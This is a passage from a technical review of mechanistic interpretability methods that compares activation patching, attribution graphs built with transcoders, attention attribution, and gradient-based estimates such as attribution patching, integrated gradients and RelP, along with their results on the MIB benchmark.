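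Chen and colleagues ran a broader test on ordinary text. They gave each component they tested two scores, summed over 1,000 sentences: how strongly it writes into what later attention layers read, and how strongly it writes into what later MLP layers read. They then subtracted the component's output from the inputs to one kind of layer and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the average within-layer rank correlation between the scores and the decline in prediction was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention layers and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP layers. Scores computed from ordinary forward passes on a sample of text can therefore predict fairly well which components matter to the model in general. They are weaker evidence about a specific behaviour, because a component can be essential for ordinary text without affecting the choice between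 "Mary" and "John".

### One circuit per prompt

Most circuit studies average over many prompts. Franco and colleagues instead traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt that the model answered correctly, up to 3,000 prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by which name came first. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they grouped mostly by the wording of the sentence.

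Head 9.9 appeared in both of GPT-2's groups, but the signals it read at the last token pointed in partly opposite directions. An analysis that recorded only which heads take part would have missed this. The removal test can also establish this kind of finding, because it concerns what determines one head's attention.

To work out what the signals mean, Franco and colleagues gave a language model the passages of ordinary text where each signal was strongest and had it write a description. A second language model then judged whether the description fitted 20 of those passages and 20 random ones. They counted a signal as interpretable if the description fitted its passages significantly more often than the random ones. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

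The test shows that a description predicts where a signal is strong, but it doesn't show what the signal does in the model. For example, when the indirect object is the second name, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", head 8.6 sends head 9.9 a signal labelled as the second element in a parallel pair or sequence. The label suggests that the model finds "Kelly" by looking for the second of two names, but many of the passages behind the label come from program code and mathematics, with variables such as "arr1" and "arr2". To test this explanation, one could add the signal at "Jack" instead of "Kelly" and see whether the model changes its answer.

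### The case against patching

Speed is the most obvious reason to avoid patching. Ferrando and Voita report that information flow routes took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 indirect-object examples, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated circuit search that uses patching. Not every method that uses one forward pass is this fast. ACC++ takes about 5 to 10 seconds per prompt for GPT-2 small, so 50 prompts would take between 4 and 8 minutes. Although ACC++ traces a separate circuit for each prompt and ran on CPUs instead of a GPU, its saving over patching is much smaller than the roughly 100-fold saving from information flow routes.

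Ferrando and Voita also object that patching needs contrast prompts, the second prompts that supply its replacement values. Researchers have to design these by hand, which limits patching to behaviours with a suitable template. Information flow routes work on any text. Ferrando and Voita applied them to 1,000 ordinary sentences in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and found heads that were active mainly on code or on languages other than English, which would have been hard to do with contrast prompts. However, the objection doesn't apply to all interventions. Replacing activations with zeros needs no second prompt, and replacing them with averages needs only a reference set of text.

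Ferrando and Voita also argue that patching is fragile because its result depends on the contrast prompt. Their example is the greater-than task, in which a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 32. Earlier researchers had found a circuit for this task by patching, using contrast prompts with "01" in place of "32". But they found that the circuit's heads were just as active on the "01" prompts. They explain that the model still has to compare numbers there, since "00" would be wrong. When they replaced "01" with "00", the heads became less important.

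These results are compatible with the patching study, although Ferrando and Voita suppose that they contradict it. A head can be equally active on two prompts but carry different information. It may carry the information that the answer must exceed 32 on the original prompt, and that it must exceed 1 on the contrast prompt. Swapping one output for the other would change the answer, so patching would detect the head, but a measure of how often the head is active would not. The comparison between "01" and "00" uses only information flow scores, so it doesn't show how patching results would differ.

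They are right that patching results depend on the contrast, as Heimersheim and Nanda had shown by varying the names. But each contrast defines a different estimand. Patching with "01" measures what distinguishes a late starting year from an early one, while patching with "00" comes closer to measuring what the model does when it compares numbers at all. Both results can be correct, as long as researchers report the contrast along with the circuit.

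Methods that use one forward pass still require this choice of comparison. When ACC++ removes a pair, it compares the component's recorded contribution with a contribution of zero. Information flow routes needed sentences with three different names to separate the heads that serve the task from those that appear in every graph. Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty with UNPACK. They needed matched prompts to see that it gave first-layer components high credit whether or not a name repeated. When no name repeated, patching-circuit components in layers 2 to 6 appeared less often in the traces, by 30 to 70 percentage points, while those in the first layer appeared about as often. They had no suitable contrast for the greater-than task, so they couldn't separate the components that compare years from those that get credit on any prompt.

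## Attribution graphs: exact in a substitute model, uncertain in the original

ACC++ stops at MLP layers because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a mixture of whatever is in the stream, so an MLP's output isn't a sum of separate contributions from its inputs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by replacing the MLP layers with a trained substitute whose parts are easier to follow. They then compute an attribution graph, a map of how the substitute's parts influence each other and the output on one prompt. Their employer, the AI company Anthropic, has used the method on one of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

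### Replacing the MLP layers

A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the same input. It usually has many more units than the MLP has neurons, but training penalises it for using many at once, so only a few are active on any token. Researchers call these units features, and many respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of Texas. Each feature measures the residual stream along one direction, its encoder. If the measurement exceeds a threshold, the feature becomes active at that strength and adds a proportional multiple of a fixed vector, its decoder, to the output.

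In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The substitute for the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

where a_k lists the activations of the features at layer k, and D_{k→ℓ} contains the vectors that they write to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared distance between these outputs and the real ones, plus the penalty on active features.

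Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest ones had average reconstruction errors of about 11.5% and 21.7%. When they ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs, the most likely next token was the same as the original's on 50% of test prompts. (They had left out easy prompts, on which the original was right with at least 80% confidence.)

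Most of the computing time goes into training the transcoder, before any graph is made. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. Once the transcoder is trained, each prompt takes from seconds at 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two at 14 billion, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses transcoders for Qwen-3 models.

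### How freezing makes influence linear

The substitute agrees with the original only half the time, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at the values from the original's run. For every layer and token, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's. What they call the local replacement model then has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that they match because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture.

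With attention weights and divisors held constant, only additions and multiplications by fixed matrices lie between one feature's output and another's input. The influence of feature s on a later feature t is therefore linear, and the graph records it as an edge:

edge(s → t) = a_s · w_{s→t}

w_{s→t} = Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_s^ℓ is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder of t. The matrix J_ℓ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a vector from layer ℓ to where t reads. The sum runs from the layer of s to the layer before t.

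Suppose s is active at 2 and w is 1.5, so the edge is 3. If the token encoding contributes −1 to t and an error term contributes 0.5, the total input to t is 2.5. This is above t's threshold of 1, so t is active at 2.5. Deleting s would lower the input by exactly the edge's value, from 2.5 to −0.5, and switch t off. The activation of t would fall by only 2.5, because it can't go below zero.

Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path can't be traced back past them.

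### What an edge proves

An edge from s to t is a direct effect in the local replacement model on one prompt. It gives how much deleting s would change t's input if every other feature, error term, attention weight and normalization divisor kept its value. This follows from the model's equations, without an experiment.

Part of the result also holds in the original model. If an experimenter subtracted the vectors of s from the original's MLP outputs and froze everything else in the same way, the residual stream would change by the calculated amount at the point where t reads it in the substitute model. But the original has an MLP layer instead of feature t, and that layer may respond to the change differently from the transcoder.

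The toy network from earlier sections, with h = 2x, g = max(0, h − 3) and y = g + x, shows how much the responses can differ. Here g stands in for the MLP, and the table compares three substitutes for it on the input x = 3, where h = 6. The last column shows the result of patching h to 4 while holding the error term at its recorded value.

| Rule for g | Value from the rule | Error term | Output y | y after patching h to 4 |
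|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, h − 3), the original | 3 | none | 6 | 4 |
| h/2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| h/10 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 6 | 5.8 |
| always 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

All three substitutes give the right output, even the one that computes nothing, so an exact match on the prompt is no evidence about mechanism. Inferring that an edge in a substitute's graph also holds in the original model requires three further assumptions.

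One assumption is that the error terms are small. The graph treats them as constants, but in the original model, the part of the MLP that the transcoder missed also responds to changes upstream. Researchers track the influence of these errors with the replacement score, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines as the fraction of influence from the input tokens to the predicted token that passes through no error node. On an example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37. *Cross-Layer TopK* improves the score by 0.04 over a comparison method with the same number of active features. But a high score doesn't establish that the mechanism is right. In the table, h/2 has no error, yet it predicts half the true effect.

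Another assumption is that the substitute computes its outputs in the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a transcoder with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function. Cross-layer transcoders add the risk of collapsing steps that the original computes separately. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produce a chain of seven steps through features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version replaces the chain with features in the first layer that write to all the later ones. If the original passes the information along step by step, an ablation halfway would break the chain in the original but not in the substitute. We can't tell from recordings whether the original works step by step, just as we couldn't tell networks A and B apart.

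Agreement on outputs doesn't settle this either, because a substitute can produce the same tokens through a different computation. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a replacement model that chose the same next token as a 0.6-billion-parameter original 98.7% of the time. The paper's conclusion that transcoder quality can't explain why one type of circuit was missing at that size is therefore too strong.

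The remaining assumption is that freezing the attention patterns doesn't leave important parts of the mechanism out of the graph. An edge can show that a head carried information from one token to another, but not why the head attended there.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to a run in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds "Austin" to the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might find the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities.

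The features in the graph were sorted by hand into groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both promote "say Austin" features and the word "Austin" itself. Direct edges also run from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the graph contains both the two-step route and a shortcut.

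This leads to two predictions about the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features should weaken "Texas" and "say Austin" but not affect "say a capital", while suppressing "capital" should weaken "say a capital" but not affect "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues fixed the feature groups before running any tests, then set one group at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both predictions held. With "Dallas" suppressed, the model named other state capitals, and with "say a capital" suppressed, it gave words that weren't capitals.

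The researchers also took the "California" features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. The experimenters compute altered MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, hold them fixed, and let only the later layers respond. Lindsey and colleagues explain that direct effects on features before that layer are certain to match the graph, so the procedure itself could partly guarantee a drop in "Texas" activity. They rely most on changes in the model's answer, which the procedure does not guarantee.

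The answer "Sacramento" is therefore good evidence that features for a state help determine which capital the original model names, but it doesn't show how much the ordinary answer depends on them. Setting features to negative values goes beyond removing them, and a strong enough push towards California could override a shortcut that normally contributes most to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues report often needing such strong settings to change a prediction, and suspect that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

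### How well graphs predict ablations

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically, using a score for influence along all paths, including indirect ones. To compute it, they took the absolute value of every edge weight, rescaled the weights into each node to sum to one, multiplied the weights along each path and added the products.

When each feature was ablated on 20 prompts, the influence score predicted the size of the change in the model's predictions better than direct edges did, and direct edges did better than the strength of the feature's activation.

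Ameisen and colleagues then compared the influence the graph assigned one feature over another with how much the second changed when they ablated the first. The Spearman correlation was 0.72. This is much better than the agreement Nadaf found between attribution and patching in reward models, but the test was easier. They held attention weights fixed, as the graph does, and they acknowledge that this makes direct edges almost guaranteed to be correct. The comparison also ignores signs, so a feature that suppressed another would still count as a success if the graph showed it promoting the other.

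In their third test, which didn't depend on particular paths, they made the same small change to the residual stream in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. They froze attention in both models, so these figures exclude any error from freezing it.

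Attribution graphs are fairly reliable about what happens a layer or two after a change, but much less reliable about long chains. This matters because a graph is interesting mainly when it traces a chain from prompt to answer. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

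Some failures of attribution graphs have a clear cause. When the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question wrongly, the explanation may be that a "can't answer" feature stayed off, and the graph would omit that feature.

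### Adding attention to the graphs

Frozen attention causes the other main failure. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why a head attended to that word. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War likewise leads back to the letter B without showing how the model picked it.

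Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend attribution graphs to cover attention scores. As in ACC++, they write a head's score for a pair of tokens as a sum, but their sum is over pairs of features, one at each token, plus terms for biases and errors. They list the feature pairs with the largest terms and calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph.

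For "Sally", the important heads matched features for names of aunts and uncles at the two tokens. When the experimenters removed the feature at "Sally" from the input that 3 to 10% of the model's heads use to compute attention scores, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed the answer. Error nodes still hid part of how the model had identified the correct answer.

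To separate the heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which split the stream into features and don't imitate the MLPs. Influence through an MLP is then no longer linear, so those edges are no longer exact, as they were with transcoders. The pairs also explain a head's score for one token but not how that score competes with the scores for other tokens, which ACC++ takes into account. For example, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses ACC++ on the Dallas prompt to identify the head in Gemma-2 2B that moves "Austin" from "Dallas" to the last token.

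One could also change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further until most attention connections have no effect. Over ten graphs, accounting for 90% of the influence between features took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. These shorter explanations apply to the retrained model, though, and the original may work differently.

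### Do transcoders compute what MLPs compute?

An analyst can test a transcoder's mechanism without intervening on the model by comparing its slopes with those of the real MLP. The slopes at a recorded input form the Jacobian, which describes how each output would respond to a small change in each input. In the toy example, the slope of g at h = 6 is 1, while the slope of h/2 is 0.5, so the comparison shows that the substitute has a different mechanism even though its output is correct. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposal to penalise such differences during training. Matching slopes would still guarantee agreement only for small changes around the recorded inputs.

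In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 public transcoders and found that many features are near copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies make up around half of the features active at a given time. When they compared slopes in Gemma 3 4B, most of the match between transcoder and MLP came from these copies. The other features matched poorly and varied more between training runs.

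They also built a simpler substitute that keeps only the most active neurons and applies one trained linear correction to their output. It reproduced the original's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. So some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour. Transcoders were better at representing specific phrases. Their features responded to the right two-word phrase in 75.6% of cases, while single neurons almost never did. A feature can therefore be labelled correctly and still be a poor guide to how the MLP computes its output. The case for treating edges as hypotheses is now stronger than it was in 2025.

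The transcoder may be unnecessary if the model's own neurons are good enough. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces graphs through the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, which removes reconstruction error. In tests that replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on subject-verb agreement.

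Arora and colleagues keep the other assumptions. They freeze attention weights and divisors, and they treat part of each neuron's nonlinear function as a constant. Where two quantities multiply, they halve the slope to make the scores add up correctly, so the scores are no longer true slopes. Their edges are exact for a linear version of the model on one prompt, so confirming them also requires interventions.

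On a version of the Dallas question, they found 257 high-scoring neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same kinds of groups as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name other states' capitals, as the graph predicted. Scaling could change the model's top answer for every group except the one for the word "state", or five of the six.

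## Gradients as approximate interventions

In their neuron graphs, Arora and colleagues use gradients to predict how the output would respond to changes in activations, without making those changes. For one activation in a run, let F(a) be the logit difference, or any other measure of the output, when that activation has the value a and everything downstream recomputes. The gradient of F at the recorded value is the effect of an arbitrarily small patch, per unit of change.

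### Attribution patching

Suppose a patch replaces the recorded value a with a′, the value on a contrast prompt. Its exact effect is F(a′) − F(a), and by Taylor's theorem

F(a′) − F(a) = (a′ − a) · ∇F(a) + terms in higher powers of (a′ − a)

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion. The gradient accounts for every path from the activation to the output, so the result estimates the total effect, whereas direct logit attribution measures only the direct effect.

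One forward pass on each prompt records a and a′ for every component. A single backward pass on the original prompt then gives every gradient, because it starts at the output and computes each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it. The last step is one dot product per component. The method therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

The estimate is exact if F is linear between a and a′. In the toy network with h = 2x, g = max(0, h − 3) and y = g + x, the input x = 3 gives h = 6, and the gradient of y with respect to h is 1. Patching h to 2 gives an estimate of −4, but the true effect is −3 because g can't fall below zero.

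*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extends the method to edges, the connections between components. It estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient with respect to the receiving component's input. The paper also warns against measuring the output with the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after a patch, which is a common choice. This divergence can't be negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so an unpatched run is always at its minimum. The gradients there are all zero, which makes all the estimates zero too.

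### Flat regions

The error is much larger when F is nearly flat at the recorded value but steep elsewhere. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises from 0 to 1 and levels off at both ends. Moving z from 6 to −6 lowers σ by about 0.995. The slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the first-order estimate for this move of 12 units is a drop of about 0.03. Starting on the steep part overestimates the drop instead. Moving z from 0 to −6 lowers σ by about 0.5, but the estimate is 1.5.

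Attention weights behave the same way. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one token's key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid of that token's score. For a head that gives "Mary" 99.75% of its attention, the gradient-based estimate of the effect of changing the key at "Mary" will therefore be very small. When they compared estimates with real patches in Pythia-12B, many of the important components that the gradient had missed were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a lot. Their improved method, AtP*, therefore recomputes the attention weights exactly before using gradients. For all queries and keys together, this extra step takes less computation than two forward passes.

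### Effects that cancel

Gradient estimates can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects are large but nearly cancel. Suppose patching a head directly lowers the logit difference by 1.00, and later components respond by raising it 0.90, for a total effect of −0.10. If the gradient overestimates that response by 10%, as 0.99, the estimated total is −0.01, a tenth of its true size. Self-repair produces such opposing effects, so there is particular reason to doubt the estimates for heads with backups.

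AtP* includes a second correction for this problem, called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer that contains the response, the head's estimate rises to its full direct effect of 1.00. In a 24-layer model where one layer contains the whole response, the head's final score would be about 0.05. That is half the true effect but five times the original estimate, so the head is more likely to rank near the top.

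To check whether cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues looked at the three neurons in Pythia-12B whose ranking GradDrop had corrected most. In two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another.

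### Integrated gradients

A more general solution is to measure the slope along the whole way from a to a′. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

F(a′) − F(a) = ∫₀¹ (a′ − a) · ∇F(a + t(a′ − a)) dt

This equation is exact for any smooth F. For the sigmoid, integrating the slope from 6 to −6 recovers the full drop of 0.995. A computer has to approximate the integral with a finite number of slopes, but five evenly spaced ones (at 4.8, 2.4, 0, −2.4 and −4.8) already give 1.005.

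Each of these slopes requires a run in which the activation has an intermediate value. Integrated gradients therefore intervene on the model, and they save computation only if a few runs can be used for many components at once. Mueller and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The activation version moves one layer at a time from its recorded values to its contrast values. The input version blends the token encodings of the two prompts, and the network computes everything else from the blend, so the number of runs equals the number of steps, regardless of how many layers there are.

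These shortcuts estimate something other than the effect of patching one activation. The earlier network computes h1 = x and h2 = x and outputs h1 AND h2, which can be written as h1 × h2. When x = 1, patching either activation to 0 lowers the output by 1. The input version moves both activations together. The slope with respect to h1 is h2, and vice versa, and both average 0.5 along the path, so each activation gets a score of −0.5. The activation version gives the same scores if both activations are in the layer it moves. The scores add up to the change in output when both are set to 0, but neither equals the effect of patching that activation alone. Plain attribution patching gives the correct score of −1 for each.

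Arora and colleagues identify another weakness of the input version. This version averages the slopes before multiplying by the activation's total change, which is accurate only if the activation changes at a roughly constant rate as the inputs blend. An older method, conductance, avoids this problem by multiplying each slope by the change in the activation at that step.

### Relevance patching

Another approach, relevance patching (RelP), still uses one backward pass but replaces the slopes. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes the replacements from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that explains a classifier's output by passing credit back through its layers. The method follows the same rules as the neuron graphs of Arora and colleagues, including frozen attention weights. For a neuron whose nonlinear function has the form x · s(x), it treats s(x)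 as a constant.

RelP's rule for neurons avoids some of the flat regions. Many recent models use the function x · σ(x), which has its minimum of −0.28 at x = −1.28. The slope there is zero, so attribution patching predicts that setting x to zero would have no effect. RelP instead uses σ(−1.28), about 0.22, as the slope and correctly predicts a rise of 0.28. This is the slope of the straight line from the origin through the recorded point, so the estimate is exact for a patch to zero but usually not for other values.

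Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real patches on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts, in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. RelP agreed better with patching throughout. The difference was greatest for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP was also clearly better on the residual stream. Nanda had found that a patch there changes many large numbers at once and that normalisation makes the response nonlinear.

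The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that attention may need better rules. Freezing the attention weights is a likely cause, because it hides the main effect of the S-inhibition heads, as it does in information flow routes.

RelP also compares well with integrated gradients. In Pythia-70M, it found circuits for subject-verb agreement that preserved the model's behaviour about as well as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP in almost all their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, using one backward pass instead of ten.

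### How MIB scores a circuit

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB*, tests whether such scores pick out good circuits. Its four tasks are indirect-object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each method scores the edges of a model. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring edges, patches all the others with activations from a contrast prompt, and calculates

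faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

where m is the logit difference and the empty circuit is the model with everything patched. It does this for ten sizes of circuit, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size. The circuit-model distance is the area between this curve and a horizontal line at 1. Lower is better, and a circuit that exaggerates the model's preference loses as much as one that falls equally short.

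A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they contained every edge would score 0.75, because the two largest circuit sizes are 50% and 100% of the edges. Random circuits score about the same. The table gives the results on the indirect-object task, where the contrast prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
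| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Edge attribution patching, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Edge attribution patching, contrast prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients, input version | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients, activation version | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |

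Integrated gradients scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on all four models. Information flow routes, which rate each vector by how close it is to the sum it is part of, scored between 0.42 and 0.83, no better than random circuits on the two largest models. Integration helped most on Qwen-2.5, where plain gradients scored 0.15. But it made scores worse on the harder science questions in Llama-3.1, where plain gradients scored 0.18, the input version of integrated gradients 0.22 and the activation version 0.37.

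The scoring favours methods that use contrast prompts, because the benchmark patches the excluded edges with activations from the same kind of prompt. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage, and it appears in the results for two versions of edge attribution patching. Both use gradients, but one estimates the effect of replacing activations with their values on contrast prompts and the other with averages. In GPT-2 small, the first scores 0.03 and the second 0.29 (lower is better). Information flow routes use neither contrast prompts nor the answer that the benchmark tests, so part of their poor score comes from estimating a different quantity from the one the benchmark measures. But the version of edge attribution patching that uses averages still beats them on every model, so the scoring can't explain the whole gap.

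### A model with a known circuit

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small transformer to contain a particular circuit for the indirect-object task. Because they knew the true circuit, they could score methods without any ablation. They used the AUROC, the probability that a random edge from the true circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one should score about 0.5.

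The activation version of integrated gradients scored highest, at 0.81. Information flow routes and the input version of integrated gradients both scored 0.71. Edge attribution patching scored slightly higher with averages (0.78) than with contrast prompts (0.73), so the advantage of contrast prompts disappeared once the scoring no longer used them. Exact edge patching, which measures the effects that the gradient methods estimate, scored 0.28.

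Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations for this result. The first is that exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. The second is that it tests one edge at a time, which may poorly predict what happens when many edges change together. The second explanation doesn't account for the gap, since edge attribution patching estimates the same one-edge effects and scored far higher. Using fewer examples makes the scores noisier, but noise should move a ranking towards 0.5, not well below it.

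A score of 0.28 means the reversed ranking would have scored 0.72, so the signs of the effects may partly explain the low score. For example, if an edge in the true circuit lowers the logit difference, a ranking by signed effect would put it near the bottom. Random rankings averaged only 0.44 over three attempts, so chance may also have contributed. Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 small, so the result on one small artificial model is weak evidence that gradients find circuits better than the patches they approximate.

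### Later results on MIB

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises a competition based on the benchmark, in which signs also mattered. One team noticed that an edge's integrated-gradient score could be positive on some examples and negative on others. They resampled the training data many times and dropped edges whose sign wasn't stable. Combined with an improved way of choosing the remaining edges, this gave distances of 0.01 to 0.04 on the indirect-object task, about the same as integrated gradients alone. On the questions about colours in Llama-3.1, the method's distance was 0.45, much worse than the 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching.

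Another team averaged the scores from three gradient methods with those from a slower method that learns which edges to remove. The distances again improved little, because the best methods already scored close to zero. The gains were clearer on the benchmark's second measure, the area under the faithfulness curve, which is higher for circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the full model. For GPT-2 small, the combined method scored 2.43 and the input version of integrated gradients scored 1.85. A circuit can score above 1 because it can leave out components that work against the right answer, such as head 10.7.

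Arora and colleagues later tested RelP on Llama-3.1 and called it the best attribution method on the benchmark. They reported only their best variant of RelP, and its average distance over the tasks was 0.08, the same as for plain edge attribution patching. It did best on the harder science questions, where it scored 0.15. The improvement is much smaller than the correlations with patching in GPT-2 Large would suggest.

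### How closely gradients match patches

A method can find good circuits even if its individual estimates are poor, because the important edges only need to rank near the top. Syed and colleagues found that edge attribution patching recovered published circuits better overall than ACDC, an automated search that patches edges. But in a small model that completes Python documentation, its estimates fit the effects of real patches weakly (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large. When they gradually moved the edges with the largest errors from their recorded values to their contrast values, the effect levelled off along the way, so the initial slope overstated it.

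Two studies from 2026 report very different levels of agreement between gradient estimates and exact patches. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) used gradients to estimate the effects of sparse autoencoder features in the middle of Gemma-2 2B, then compared the estimates for 1,000 randomly chosen features with the results of exact patching. The rank correlation was 0.838 overall and above 0.95 among the 5% of features with the highest gradient scores. The higher correlation supports using gradients to rank the leading candidates, but it doesn't show whether the gradient missed important features, because those would have low scores and fall outside the top 5%.

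The agreement also depended on the type of intervention. The rank correlation was only 0.36 with the effects of setting features to zero, and only 0.19, which could be due to chance, with the effects of setting them to their averages. The 0.36 is puzzling because Sarkar and Deka score a feature by multiplying its activation by its gradient, which is the first-order estimate of the effect of setting it to zero. Until someone explains this, the correlation of 0.838 shouldn't count as evidence that gradients predict ablations.

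*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compares gradient estimates with patching in two models that control robots. The experimenters changed the wording of the instructions and patched the attention outputs in the part of each model that generates movements. The correlation between the estimates and the patching results was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which isn't statistically significant (p = 0.49).

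Some of the gradient's worst predictions for π0.5 came from instructions with the direction reversed, such as "left" changed to "right". In four layers, the gradient predicted almost no effect on the model's error, but patching in the activations from the correct instruction reduced that error by roughly 0.05 to 0.35. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251 but hardly changed the ordinary correlation, so reversed directions were only part of the problem.

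The paper suggests that nonlinear effects build up over the layers between a patch and the output, which would explain why the estimates for π0.5's early layers were especially poor. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because the corresponding part of GR00T has 32 layers and the estimates there were good. Patch size can't explain the difference either, since the patches replaced a whole layer's attention output in both models.

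The more important difference is probably whether the output changes roughly linearly between the recorded value and its replacement. In a flat region, such as the sigmoid at 6, we would expect an estimate near zero even when the true effect is large, and the paper also mentions saturation as a possible cause of this mismatch. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, as AtP* does, would be a good test of this explanation. The GPT-2 Large results also fit it, because RelP changed only the slopes, not the patches, yet raised the correlation from almost zero to 0.956.

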